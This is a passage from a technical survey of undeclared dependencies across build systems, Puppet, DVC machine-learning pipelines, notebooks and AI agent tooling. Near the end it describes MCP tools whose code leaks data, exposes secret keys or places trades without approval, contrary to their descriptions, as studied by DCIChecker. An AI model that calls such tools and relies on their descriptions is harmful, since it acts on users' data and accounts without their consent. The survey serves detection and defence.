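Most of the Make faults were undeclared headers. In one of the Gradle faults, the tests in a project called kscript relied on a directory of files that the test task did not declare, so Gradle would not repeat the tests after those files changed. Similarly, a model evaluation stage that did not declare its test set would keep its old score after the test set changed.

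To confirm the missing inputs and outputs, the researchers changed each file, ran the build again and checked that the affected task did not run. They checked the ordering faults by hand. They also sent fixes to 71 projects, and developers in 45 of them accepted fixes for 235 faults. The researchers report no false alarms.

The confirmation test shows that the build tool would ignore a change to the file, but not that the change would alter the output, since an edit to a header may only correct a comment. In the earlier notation, the counts measure T − cl(D), which may include files outside D\*.

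Tracing with BuildFS roughly doubled build time, and comparing the trace with the declarations took less than a second on average. An older tool, mkcheck, changes each source file in turn and rebuilds. On the same Make projects, it took 74 times as long as BuildFS on average, and it took 3.3 days on one of them, Ghostscript. BuildFS is faster because it observes only one build, so it can miss a fault in a build that reads different files on different days.

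### Checking every change to a project

A full traced build is still too slow to repeat after every change to a large project. In tests for *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the computer-vision library OpenCV took more than two hours to build. The paper's tool, EChecker, traces one full build and then updates its list of dependencies with each commit (a saved set of code changes).

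Tracing only the tasks that Make reruns would not be enough. When a header missing from the declaration changes, Make does not recompile the files that use it, so the new trace contains nothing about those files. EChecker therefore also reads the changed `#include` lines, which name the headers a source file needs. If a commit changes the build command for a target that Make has not rebuilt, EChecker rebuilds that target under the tracer.

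Lyu and colleagues ran EChecker on 20 consecutive commits from each of 12 projects. It reported 1,635 missing dependencies and 663 redundant ones, which the build script declares but the build does not use. To verify the missing dependencies, they changed each file's timestamp and checked whether Make rebuilt the target. To verify the redundant ones, they deleted each from the declaration and tried to build the target.

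Only 32 of the reports were false, all from the cJSON project, where a faulty command left an old link in place during incremental builds. BuildFS, which cannot detect redundant dependencies, reported 1,600 missing dependencies on the same commits. Of these reports, 187 were false, and BuildFS failed to report 206 dependencies that were missing. In one project it made 169 false reports because it treated "all", a label for a group of targets, as a file. The clean results that Sotiropoulos and colleagues reported for BuildFS therefore did not hold on a new set of projects.

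The Python interpreter dominates these totals, with 915 of the missing dependencies and 640 of the redundant ones. Lyu and colleagues found no missed faults, but their reference list came from tracing the same default configuration, so a file that matters only in another configuration would be absent from both the list and the results. Their test for redundant dependencies has a similar weakness, since a target that builds without a file in one configuration may need it in another.

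EChecker was 85 times as fast as BuildFS on average, with a median of 16. Of the commits that both tools could handle, only the 68 that changed a build script or an `#include` line could have introduced a new error, and for those the median was about 6. In exchange for speed, EChecker provides weaker evidence for some dependencies, because it infers them from the source code. An `#include` line indicates only that a file may need a header, whereas a trace shows that the compiler opened it.

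### Server configuration with Puppet

The same comparison works outside builds. Programs for Puppet, a server configuration tool, declare which packages to install, which files should exist and which services should run. Puppet may set these up in any order unless the program specifies one. A program can also declare a notification, which restarts a service when a file the service uses changes. Sotiropoulos, Mitropoulos and Spinellis (2019), in *Detecting Missing Dependencies and Notifiers in Puppet Programs*, mention an outage at GitHub that began with a missing notification.

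The checker for Puppet programs traces one run of each program with strace and uses Puppet's own progress messages to assign file accesses to the declared items. It then finds every pair of items where one writes a file that the other reads. It reports a missing ordering if no chain of declared dependencies connects the two, and a missing notification if the reader is a service and no chain of notifications leads to it.

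One of the faulty programs sets up NTP, a service that keeps a computer's clock accurate. The author meant the service to restart whenever its settings file changed. But the code adds this dependency only if the file's path equals the value `true`, and a path is text, so the test always fails and Puppet leaves the dependency out. The trace shows that the service reads the settings file as it starts. Without the dependency, Puppet might start the service before writing the file, and a later change to the file would not take effect until something else restarted the service. Someone reading the program could easily think that it declares the dependency. The checker avoids this mistake by using the list of dependencies that Puppet compiles from the program.

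Two popular modules (reusable Puppet programs) had a fault that could destroy a log. If someone deletes the log file of a running service, Puppet creates a new file with the same name. Without a notification, the service does not restart and keeps writing to the deleted file. The new log stays empty while the service appears to work normally.

The checker found 57 faults in 30 of the 351 modules. Of these faults, 43 were missing orderings and 14 were missing notifications. The researchers reproduced every fault by hand and sent fixes to 21 of the projects, 16 of which accepted them. They found false alarms in seven modules where two items changed the same file but the order did not matter, for example because one set the file's permissions and the other its contents. Another false alarm came from a module that reloaded a service's settings with its own command. The average trace was 84 megabytes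 and took 9 seconds to analyse, not counting the traced run.

### Rattle: dependencies taken from the trace

All these tools look for mistakes in declarations that people wrote by hand. Rattle, by Spall and colleagues, does not need handwritten declarations. Spall and colleagues cite a 2017 count by Bezemer and colleagues of more than 1.2 million undeclared dependencies in four projects that use Make. With Rattle, a programmer supplies only a list of commands in an order that works. On later builds, Rattle skips a command if the files it read and wrote all still match their stored digests.

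Rattle's guarantee depends on the build having no hazards. Spall and colleagues define a hazard as a command writing a file that an earlier command has read or written. If a build finishes without a hazard, every file that a command read or wrote has stayed the same since then, because a later write to it would have been a hazard. Running the build again would therefore change nothing.

The guarantee also covers any other order without hazards. In such an order, the first command can read only the original source files, the second can read only those files and the first command's output, and so on. Every such order therefore produces the same final files. This allows Rattle to run commands early and in parallel when it predicts no hazard.

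The proof assumes that the trace is complete and that each command's output depends only on the files it reads. The evaluation stage described earlier breaks the second assumption, because its score also depends on the environment variable AVERAGING. If someone changed only that variable, Rattle would skip the stage and keep the old score.

Spall and colleagues rebuilt successive versions of several established projects with both Make and Rattle. In one version of the text editor Vim, a change to a header affected all the compiled files, but the build script did not list that header, so Make did not rebuild them, though Rattle did. The omission seems to have caused no harm that time, by luck. For Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, Make regenerated some files on every build, even when this was unnecessary. Make's fastest build took 35 seconds and Rattle's took 12.

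Rattle is slower on a first build because it has no record yet of which commands can safely run in parallel. With four threads, Make built Node.js from scratch nearly four times as fast as Rattle. If Rattle runs a command early and causes a hazard, it restarts the whole build without running anything early. In a separate test on a small project, Rattle added 7% to build time on Linux and 46% on Windows. The Linux figure is far below the doubling of build time that Sotiropoulos and colleagues measured with strace, but Rattle's preloading method misses some programs that strace would trace.

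Without a handwritten declaration, an auditor also has no statement of what a command was supposed to read. If a training stage opened the test set by mistake, Rattle would record the file as another dependency and rebuild correctly whenever it changed, but it would not flag the mistake.

### Dependencies declared by AI coding agents

When an AI coding agent writes a program, it often also writes a manifest, a file declaring the third-party packages the program needs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) tested the accuracy of these manifests. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks, each in four languages, which produced 600 projects. They also ran Claude Code twice more on every task in every language, for another 400 trials.

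The prompt told the agent to list every package, including those that other packages need, with exact versions. Vangala and Malik ran each project in a clean container that held little beyond the language's basic tools. If it failed, they pasted the error into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times. They did this by hand for all 1,000 trials. For each project that eventually worked, they compared three sets:

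- **declared:** the packages in the agent's first manifest;
- **installed:** the packages that the package manager installed for the final version, including indirect ones;
- **traced:** the packages whose files the final program opened when it ran.

For example, a Python manifest that lists only pandas, a data analysis package, declares one package but installs six, because pandas needs five others. Vangala and Malik found the traced set with a ptrace-based tool, matching the paths of opened files to package names. Many of the Java projects bundled all their packages into one archive, so the trace would have shown only that archive being opened. Vangala and Malik unpacked these archives first so that each package would appear separately.

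For each agent and language, the table gives average precision (the share of declared packages that the program loaded) and average recall (the share of loaded packages that the manifest declared).

| Language | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini Code Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 99% / 64% | 94% / 83% | 90% / 72% |
| Java | 94% / 74% | 94% / 68% | 95% / 52% |
| JavaScript | 93% / 41% | 21% / 14% | 4% / 18% |
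| C++ | 4% / 78% | 6% / 66% | 6% / 71% |

In Python and Java, the programs used nearly everything the agents declared, but the manifests omitted many packages that ran. The most common omissions in Python were small packages such as six and python-dateutil, which the package manager installs automatically when another package needs them. An input closure that followed package dependencies would include these packages, but the prompt required the agents to list them and they did not. Vangala and Malik's warning that no security scan examines such packages applies only to scanners that read just the manifest. A scanner that checks the installed packages would find them.

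JavaScript had the widest gap among the languages where the measure works well. Across the three agents, programs never loaded about 49% of the declared packages, and about 62% of the packages they loaded were undeclared. On average, the installed set was 11.4 times the size of the declared set, compared with 4.0 times in Java and 2.1 times in Python.

The C++ figures are weak evidence about the agents. Many C++ libraries consist only of headers, which the compiler copies into the program, so the program has no library file to open at run time. One of them, nlohmann_json, appeared in 65 manifests, and the comparison counted it as unused every time. A trace of the compiler, such as BuildFS makes, would have recorded it reading the headers. The high recall is also misleading, because Vangala and Malik set recall to 100% when a manifest listed packages and the trace contained none. Differences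 in naming may explain some of the remaining mismatches. The cryptography library OpenSSL installs a file called libcrypto, and in the study's lists of common errors, "openssl" appears 16 times as declared but unused and "crypto" appears 16 times as used but undeclared.

Repairs complicate the comparison in every language. The declared set comes from the agent's first attempt and the traced set from its last, so a package the agent dropped while fixing an error counts as declared but unused. Only 18% of Claude Code's Java projects worked at the first attempt, so most of its Java results compare the first manifest with code the agent wrote or revised later.

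After repairs, 94% to 100% of projects worked for each combination of agent and language. Some of the early failures came from undeclared inputs that a developer's own machine might have supplied. Claude Code failed at first on 32 of the C++ tasks, and in 28 of those it had assumed a system library was already installed, but the clean container lacked it. It fixed all 28 once it saw the error.

The manifests also varied between runs. Claude Code never produced the same list of packages in all three runs of a task, in any language. On average, two lists for the same task shared between 7% and 14% of the packages that appeared in either. A security review of one version would therefore be of little use for the next. Many of the packages were also unnecessary. Claude Code declared outside packages about 92% of the time on tasks that the researchers judged solvable with a language's built-in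 library alone.

### One run, one path

Vangala and Malik acknowledge that their traces, like all traces, cover only the path each program took. They assume that packages needed only on other paths are rare in their tasks, but they did not test this assumption.

In all these studies, an undeclared read in a reliable trace is direct evidence that the program read that file, but a trace with no undeclared reads is evidence only that the program made none during that run.

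Tracing more runs helps if the undeclared read happens at random. Suppose a stage reads an undeclared file in 5% of its runs, independently each time. The chance that none of 20 traced runs includes the read is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. But if the read happens only when a certain option is set, an auditor who traces the command without that option will never see the read, however many runs they trace.

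## Undeclared dependencies in 714 public machine-learning pipelines

In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often an incomplete declaration leads a team to keep an outdated result, by working through the change histories of 714 public machine-learning projects that use DVC. A trace can't show this because it only records what a program read in one run. They also set out when a stored result can safely stand in for a new one, and tested a release check built on those conditions.

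### How an old score survives a code change

When a user runs `dvc repro`, DVC works through the stages in order and skips those that still match its lock file. If a stage reruns and produces a different output, the stages that declare that output as a dependency rerun too. DVC tracks each parameter value separately. If the evaluation stage described earlier declared the pass mark in thresholds.yaml as a parameter, DVC would rerun the stage when the pass mark changed, but not when another value in the file changed.

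The evaluation stage declares three files but not metrics.py, the module that computes its score. Suppose the stage has already run with pooled averaging, so scores.json contains 0.92.

1. A programmer notices that the score hides the model's failures on urgent messages, and edits metrics.py so that it always averages the accuracy of the two classes.
2. The programmer enters `dvc repro`. DVC compares the command and the digests of the three declared files with its lock file, and they all match.
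3. DVC skips the stage, and scores.json still contains 0.92.

A new run would have produced 0.60, which is below the pass mark of 0.80. Deleting scores.json may not trigger a new run, because DVC can restore the file from its cache of earlier outputs, as described in DVC's *Running pipelines*. The option `-f` forces a new run, according to DVC's manual page *repro*, but the programmer has to know that one is necessary.

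In the DVC forum thread *Best practice for python package dependency?*, a user named rabefabi asked whether edits to an imported module would go undetected. The person who replied suggested putting each stage's code in its own directory and declaring the whole directory as a dependency, and knew of no easy way for DVC to detect dependencies automatically.

Declaring more code leads to unnecessary reruns. In another forum thread, *Code dependency improvements*, a user with many pipelines complained that DVC reruns stages after edits that cannot affect them, such as a changed comment. If the functions for creating and loading models are in the same file, editing the loading function makes DVC retrain every model. The user proposed tracing which functions each stage calls, but the person who replied said there were no plans for more flexible pipelines soon.

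### When reuse gives the same decision as rerunning everything

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla consider a team whose model must pass several checks before release, such as fairness, privacy and robustness tests. After each change, a program called the planner chooses which checks to run again. A separate program, the gate, decides whether the release may go ahead. Each check leaves a signed record, and the gate accepts an old record for a new release only if it meets six conditions:

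- its signature is genuine and belongs to someone authorised to sign for that check;
- the check still has the same declared inputs, authorised signers and maximum record age;
- the model's intended use, setting and risk tier are the same;
- the record covers every declared input, and each digest matches the version in the new release;
- the record has not expired;
- the result is a pass.

The gate approves the release if every mandatory check has such a record and the team prepared the release under the current policy. Reusing records then leads to the same decision as running every check again, provided that four things hold:

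1. Every mandatory check has a sound declaration, one that covers every input able to change its result.
2. A digest identifies the version of every declared input, or the policy states which versions count as equivalent.
3. Each check is deterministic given its declared inputs, or both approaches use the same statistical rule to decide.
4. The gate enforces the requirements above.

The proof extends the earlier argument about reusing a single check. Both approaches run every check that lacks a valid record. Rerunning a check that has a valid record would give the same result as before, so the gate receives the same results either way.

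The statistical option in the third condition supports a weaker conclusion. If a check tests a random sample and the model's true score is close to the pass mark, two runs using the same rule can lead to different decisions. Reuse and rerunning would then pass the model equally often over many trials, but could lead to different decisions about a particular release.

The gate does not use the planner's output. A faulty planner can cause unnecessary runs or delay a release, but it cannot get a release approved without a valid record for every mandatory check.

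A valid record can still describe an outdated computation. If an authorised signer had signed the 0.92 score, the record would still meet all six conditions after the edit to metrics.py. The signature would be genuine and all the declared digests would match, but the project would no longer contain the code that produced the score.

To catch such cases, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest rerunning a random sample of the reused checks and comparing the results with the stored ones. They call this shadow re-execution. If a team reruns a share r of its reused checks at each release, and a fault affects n releases, the chance that the fault escapes every time is

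(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At the same rate, the chance falls below 5% after 29 releases. To reach that level within ten releases, a team would have to rerun about 26% of its reused checks.

The formula assumes that rerunning an affected check always reveals the fault. If each release brings a new undeclared change, and only a share q of these changes alters the result, the chance of missing all n changes becomes (1 − rq)ⁿ. With q = 0.35, a figure from the audit described below, that chance is about 70% for ten changes.

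### The release-gate test

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their full gate with two simpler ones. The planner-trusting gate approves a release if every check the planner scheduled has passed, much as many automated build systems do. The signature-only gate requires a signed, passing record for each mandatory check and confirms that the release names the current policy. It does not check who signed the record or which input versions the record describes.

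All three gates approved two legitimate releases and blocked one in which a check had failed. They differed on nine manipulations and faults.

| Manipulation or fault | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner omits a fairness check that needed to run again | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Team reuses a record from a different deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
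| Someone changes a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Team presents an expired record | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Policy changes before the release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Mandatory explainability check never ran | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
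| Undeclared input to the fairness check changes | Released | Released | Released |
| **Total blocked** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

In the last case, someone changed the definition of the cohorts used in the fairness check. The check's declaration did not include it, so the old fairness record remained valid.

The full gate blocked eight manipulations, each of which broke a rule that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had designed it to enforce. The test is good evidence that the rules work as intended, but it does not show that the gate would stop eight out of nine real attempts. The design assumes that signing keys are safe and that authorised signers report what they measured, so the test did not include an authorised signer who lies.

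### Replaying 38,083 commits

To measure how often undeclared changes happen in practice, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla searched for public projects with a DVC pipeline. Of the 3,524 candidates, they kept those with at least two stages, at least one Python stage they could analyse, and at least ten usable commits. After they removed duplicates, 714 projects and 38,083 commits remained. The median project had four stages and contributed 23 commits.

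Mukhopadhyay and Nalla did the replay without running any of these pipelines. For each commit, they compared the project's files with those in the previous commit to work out which stages DVC would rerun. They then used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to find the stages whose code or configuration had changed. This analysis follows Python imports and picks up configuration files named in the code.

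To avoid false alarms, the analysis ignored edits to comments and formatting. It counted a change to a configuration file only if the name of the changed setting appeared in the stage's code. When the analysis found a change but DVC's rule would have skipped the stage, the replay counted a stale reuse.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the stage executions that would have occurred if every stage had run after every commit. This somewhat overstates the savings, since 18% of the commits changed only documentation and gave no reason to rerun any stage. Stale reuse occurred in 3.3% of commits (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.5%) and affected 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%) at least once.

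Among the stages that DVC's rule reused, 4.9% of evaluation stages were stale, compared with 2.8% of training stages and 2.0% of data-preparation stages. A stale evaluation is particularly serious because a release decision may depend on the score.

Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale reuse. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that run a Python script used at least one of the project's own code files without declaring it. About 6% did not declare the script itself. Most of these gaps did no harm, because the undeclared file rarely changed without a declared one changing too.

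The 3.3% figure is best read as a lower bound. Static analysis misses some dependencies, such as dynamically loaded modules. The replay also compares each commit only with the one before, so it counts only the first commit at which a result is out of date. If metrics.py changes in commit 5 and no declared input changes until commit 20, the score is out of date for 15 commits, but the replay counts only commit 5.

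The analysis can also produce false positives, since a stage may import a module without using the part that changed. To estimate how often this happened, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla read the code and changes in a random sample of 40 commits with stale reuse. They confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. The other four were false positives in which a shared script mentioned a metrics file but did not read it.

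In 14 of the 36 confirmed cases, the change plausibly altered the stage's output. One team had rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) for agents it was testing, and another had switched a text-cleaning step back on. Applying a share of 14 out of 40 to the whole replay suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that a new run would have changed. The sample is small, and the share's 95% interval of 22% to 50% corresponds to 0.7% to 1.7% of commits.

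It is unclear how well these figures apply to companies. Many public DVC repositories are course or personal projects, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. Those 22 had stale reuse in 3.0% of commits, which is close to the overall rate, but the interval is wide (0.6% to 10.3%). Companies may declare dependencies more carefully or less carefully, or may not use DVC at all. *Project smells* (2022) examined eight machine-learning projects at the bank ING and found that none used DVC to track data versions, although some other projects at the bank did. A team may also rerun its whole pipeline before releasing a model, so stale results in a commit may not reach the release.

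### A property valuation model

One of the 14 harmful changes came from the published machine-learning pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce initial assessed values for homes. Cook County Assessor's *model-res-avm* (2023) describes a stage that evaluates the model with standard error measures and statistics specific to property assessment. It also states that DVC skips stages whose parameters and input data have not changed.

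Until August 2024, the pipeline's declaration did not list the scripts that its stages run. In January 2024, the office changed one line of the evaluation script to handle estimates of zero or less. The old line used `pmin`, which capped every estimate at 1, so a home that the model valued at $300,000 would have entered the statistics as 1. The new line used `pmax`, which raises estimates below 1 to 1 and leaves the 300,000 unchanged. The statistics measure whether assessments are uniform and whether cheap and expensive homes are treated equitably. Because the script was not declared, running `dvc repro` after the change would have kept the old statistics.

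In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added the scripts to the declaration, and in none of the 141 afterwards. The drop to zero is almost automatic, because the analysis flags undeclared scripts and the office had declared them, though Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treat the result as an independent check on their analysis. The office's decision to declare the scripts is better evidence that the gap was real. The replay also shows only what DVC would have done. The office's instructions include steps for running the scripts by hand and forcing a complete rerun, so its staff may never have relied on an outdated statistic.

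### Import closure and other rules

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then tested whether other rules would have done better on the same commits. The main alternative adds each stage's import closure to its declared inputs. A variant also reruns every Python stage when an environment file, such as the list of packages to install, changes. A third, the fail-closed rule, works like DVC's ordinary rule but reruns the whole pipeline if a changed code, configuration, notebook or environment file does not appear in any stage's declaration.

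| Rule | Executions avoided | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting environment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVC's rule | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| DVC's rule + imports | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| DVC's rule + imports + environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fail-closed | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imports removed most of the stale reuse and increased executions by 1.8 percentage points. The fail-closed rule did no better and ran three times as many stages, because many commits change a file that no stage declares. The rule also misses a stage's undeclared use of a file if another stage declares that file, because it then treats the change as explained.

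The result for imports is partly circular. The replay tested each rule against a list of dependencies found mainly by following imports, so a rule that also follows imports would match most of the list. Both would miss a dynamically loaded module. The remaining 0.4% rate of stale reuse came from configuration files, which an import closure does not include. The replay supports import closure as a low-overhead remedy for undeclared Python modules, but the true rate of stale reuse under that rule could be well above 0.4%. Tracing the stages as they ran would be a more independent test, which Mukhopadhyay and Nalla list as future work.

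Environment files are harder to judge, because a new package version may or may not affect a given stage. DVC leaves this to its users. In fra-csl's forum thread *Declare python version and packages versions as dependencies*, the respondent explained that DVC would have to understand many programming languages to track packages itself. The respondent suggested saving the installed packages and their versions to a text file and declaring that file as a dependency.

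Shadow re-execution reduced stale reuse much less than better declarations did. When the simulated team reran 10% of reused stages and declared each missing dependency it found, commits with stale reuse fell by only 22%, even assuming every stale input changed the output, because new files kept introducing undeclared dependencies. Switching the whole project to import closure after the first discovery cut stale reuse by 55%, and using import closure from the start cut it by 87%. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend using shadow runs to find out whether a project's declarations are reliable, not to repair them one at a time.

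### Running the flagged stages again

Reading a change can only suggest that it affects a stage's output, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested some cases by running the stages. They found 124 cases of stale reuse that looked possible to run without a network connection, private data or special hardware, and sampled 40. They ran each stage twice on the commit before the change and once on the commit with it. If the first two runs agreed and the third differed, DVC would have kept an output that a new run would not produce.

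Only three of the 40 cases completed all three runs and gave the same output in the first two. In the third run, the output changed in one of these cases and stayed the same in the other two. In a fourth case, the stage worked before the change and crashed after it, so DVC would have kept a result from a stage that no longer ran. Four more cases gave different outputs in the first two runs, which made the comparison useless. The other 32 failed for reasons such as missing files, missing packages and errors in the code.

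The case with a changed output came from a project that predicts which customers will leave. Its data-preparation stage read a list of features from params.yaml but declared neither the file nor the values in it. The commit added 13 features to the list. A new run produced a different training table, but DVC would have kept the old one.

Three completed cases are far too few to estimate how often stale reuse changes a result. The failures may be more informative, because in ten of them the stage could not run from a fresh copy without a file or package that the project had not declared.

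### Notebooks

A similar fault can occur in computational notebooks, documents that combine short blocks of code with their results. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (Azaz, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents NBRewind, which saves the results of tasks that a notebook sends to other computers. For a task that runs a shell command, NBRewind computes a fingerprint from the text of the command and the contents of its declared input files. If the fingerprint matches that of an earlier task, NBRewind returns that task's saved output.

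Azaz and colleagues give the example of the command `bash process.sh data/*.csv`. If the user declares the CSV files but not `process.sh`, editing the script won't change the fingerprint, so NBRewind will return the old script's output. Tasks written as Python functions are safer in this respect because their fingerprints include the function's source code.

Azaz and colleagues did not measure how often this fault occurs. On five notebooks, NBRewind was on average 18 times as fast as a full run when nothing had changed, and about twice as fast after an edit. The edits only added new data or changed code that the fingerprints cover, so the tests could not have revealed errors caused by changes to an undeclared script.

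Cells in the same notebook can also affect each other through shared variables, usually without any declaration. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who multiplies a column of air-quality readings by 1.8 to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. A reading of 10 becomes 18. The scientist then changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns only that cell. The cell multiplies the already corrected reading, so it produces 33.3 instead of 18.5, and the resulting plot looks normal.

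FlowBook detects such problems by recording what each cell reads and comparing the notebook's variables before and after the cell runs. If a cell changes a value that it or an earlier cell has read, FlowBook blocks the cell and restores the previous state. It also marks results as outdated when their inputs may have changed. FlowBook adds a median delay of 26 milliseconds per cell.

Freund and colleagues ran 61 popular notebooks from machine-learning competitions and found 203 cells, in 48 of the notebooks, that broke FlowBook's rules. When they tested whether rerunning cells would cause visible errors, 126 of the 203 cases (62%) changed a displayed result or an output file. Another 43 changed only values that the notebook did not display, 23 rewrote the same values, and 11 were false alarms. Every notebook gave consistent results when run once from top to bottom, so a user would see these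 errors only after rerunning individual cells.

Reactive notebooks automatically rerun the cells that an edit affects, to prevent outdated results. In *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?*, Lu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, IPyflow, on 38 edits to 12 notebooks from machine-learning research. Twenty of the edits modified existing data in place in ways that IPyflow is meant to handle, and it responded incorrectly to four of these. In one case, a function used a different name for a table and deleted rows from it. IPyflow did not detect that both names referred to the same table, so cells that used the table kept their old results.

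Even when IPyflow responded correctly, it reran an average of 2.8 times as many cells as necessary, and in one notebook it spent more than 1,500 seconds on unrelated work, including refitting other models. Neither IPyflow nor Marimo, another reactive system that Lu and colleagues tested, tracks changes to files, so if one cell rewrites a settings file, a cell that reads the file may keep its old result.

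## Undeclared side effects in the tools and skills AI agents use

A Makefile or a DVC stage declares its inputs in a form that software can check. The tools an AI agent uses are usually described in a few sentences of English. The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call, without seeing the code that will run. A tool can therefore store, change or send data in ways its description does not mention, and the agent cannot know this before calling it.

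Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a database query or a file search, and supplies a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs for each. The agent's software passes these to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server then runs the tool's code. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) points out that servers often run on the user's own machine with broad privileges, and that the protocol does not check whether a tool's description matches its code.

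An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Its main file, usually called SKILL.md, describes when and how the agent should use the skill.

The wording of a tool's description strongly affects whether a model picks that tool. In one experiment in *From Docs to Descriptions* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), several servers did the same job, so random selection would have given each 20% of the calls. A server whose description met the researchers' quality standard got 72%. Developers therefore have a reason to make a description attractive, whether or not the code matches it.

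### What counts as an inconsistency

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that offers weather queries. Its code looks up the weather, but it also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want the history to make recommendations later. The description available to the user and the model doesn't mention that the tool records queries.

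Their definition separates a tool's function, F, from its effects on the world around it, E. A tool is inconsistent if

claimed F ≠ actual F, or actual E ⊈ claimed E.

The weather tool passes the first test because it reports the weather, as described. It fails the second because the description implies only a request to a weather service, and the code has three other effects.

The test for functions treats a tool as inconsistent if its description lists a function it lacks, but the test for effects allows the description to list effects the tool never has. Similarly, a sound declaration of inputs may list inputs that are never used but may not omit any that are.

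Shi and colleagues divide undeclared side effects into three types, which they illustrate with a tool described as "Search local files by name."

- **Resource use:** the tool first builds an index of the whole disk. The formal definition sets a cost threshold, but the checker described below leaves a language model to judge what is excessive.
- **State changes:** the tool makes the searched folder readable and writable by everyone on the machine, and leaves it that way.
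- **Data leakage:** the tool uploads the user's search terms to a remote server.

A tool may also do less than its description says, do more, or do something else entirely, or the description may be too vague to compare with what the tool does. It is not always clear whether something extra is a function or a side effect. One real tool is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also makes the file executable, and Shi and colleagues list this tool under both categories.

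### How DCIChecker compares a description with code

DCIChecker, the tool that Shi and colleagues built, reads a server's source code without running it. It works in five steps.

1. It finds each tool and its description. If a Python developer has not written a description, the MCP software uses the comment at the top of the function, so DCIChecker does the same.
2. It collects the tool's code, starting from the main function and following calls to the project's other functions up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of environment variables.
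3. It asks a language model whether the description and the code are consistent. This is the direct question.
4. It asks the model, separately, whether they are inconsistent. This is the reverse question.
5. If the two answers differ, even only about the type of fault, the model reads both explanations and gives a final verdict. This is arbitration.

DCIChecker asks a model both a direct and a reverse question to counteract the model's tendency to go along with the way a question is put. On 400 real pairs of descriptions and code, the direct question alone found only 47% of the inconsistent pairs. The reverse question alone found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The answers to the two questions disagreed on 153 of the 400 pairs. With arbitration, 96.00% of the pairs DCIChecker flagged were inconsistent (precision), and it flagged 97.46% of the inconsistent pairs (recall).

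That recall figure is too high for a typical collection of tools, because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 pairs the researchers chose, but only 11% of the tools with descriptions in their full survey. People who checked the 200 pairs it had passed found five inconsistent ones, or 2.5%. If the same share holds for all 15,123 tools that passed, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, so its recall was closer to 83%. With only five misses to extrapolate from, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide and gives a recall of anywhere from 68% to 92%.

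DCIChecker can also miss effects because it follows calls only three levels deep. About 15% of tools reached this limit. Only 4.7% of the calls at that point led to more of the project's own code, but another 43% led to outside libraries, whose code the model is not given. If the weather tool sent its analytics through an unfamiliar library, the model would have to infer this from the name of the call.

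### How many MCP tools are inconsistent

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.20% excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare. It found at least one inconsistent tool in 35% of the servers.

Most of these tools had a mismatched function and not a hidden side effect. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

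| Main fault | Tools | Share of inconsistent tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a function it lacks | about 675 | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| Other mismatched function | about 759 | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| Undeclared side effect | about 473 | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Total | 1,907 | 100% | 9.93% |

The survey's figure for undeclared side effects is about one tool in 40, not one in ten. This is probably an undercount, because the survey lists each tool only under its main fault. For example, one tool's description says that it asks for the user's approval before placing an order on a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code places the order immediately. The tool lacks a function it claims to have, and the result is a trade the user did not approve.

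Some of the side effects expose private data. One PDF converter is described as working locally but uploads the document to an outside company. Another tool is described as only repeating a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply.

In an earlier survey of 10,240 servers, Li and colleagues found that about 13% had descriptions matching less than 80% of what their code did. One server, zerops-mcp, offered read-only access to GitHub but contained a function that changes user information. The 13% is not comparable with the 9.93% because Li and colleagues scored whole servers, used files such as the project's README as the description, and ignored functions that a server claimed but lacked. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method and ran it on their 197 inconsistent real pairs, of which it found 90.

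### SkillConsist and the two-way comparison of skills

Skills are harder to check because the file type does not show which parts are declarations. An instruction in SKILL.md to run a script and upload the result is part of the implementation, since the agent will carry it out, but a sample command in the same file may be a declaration because it implies that an option works.

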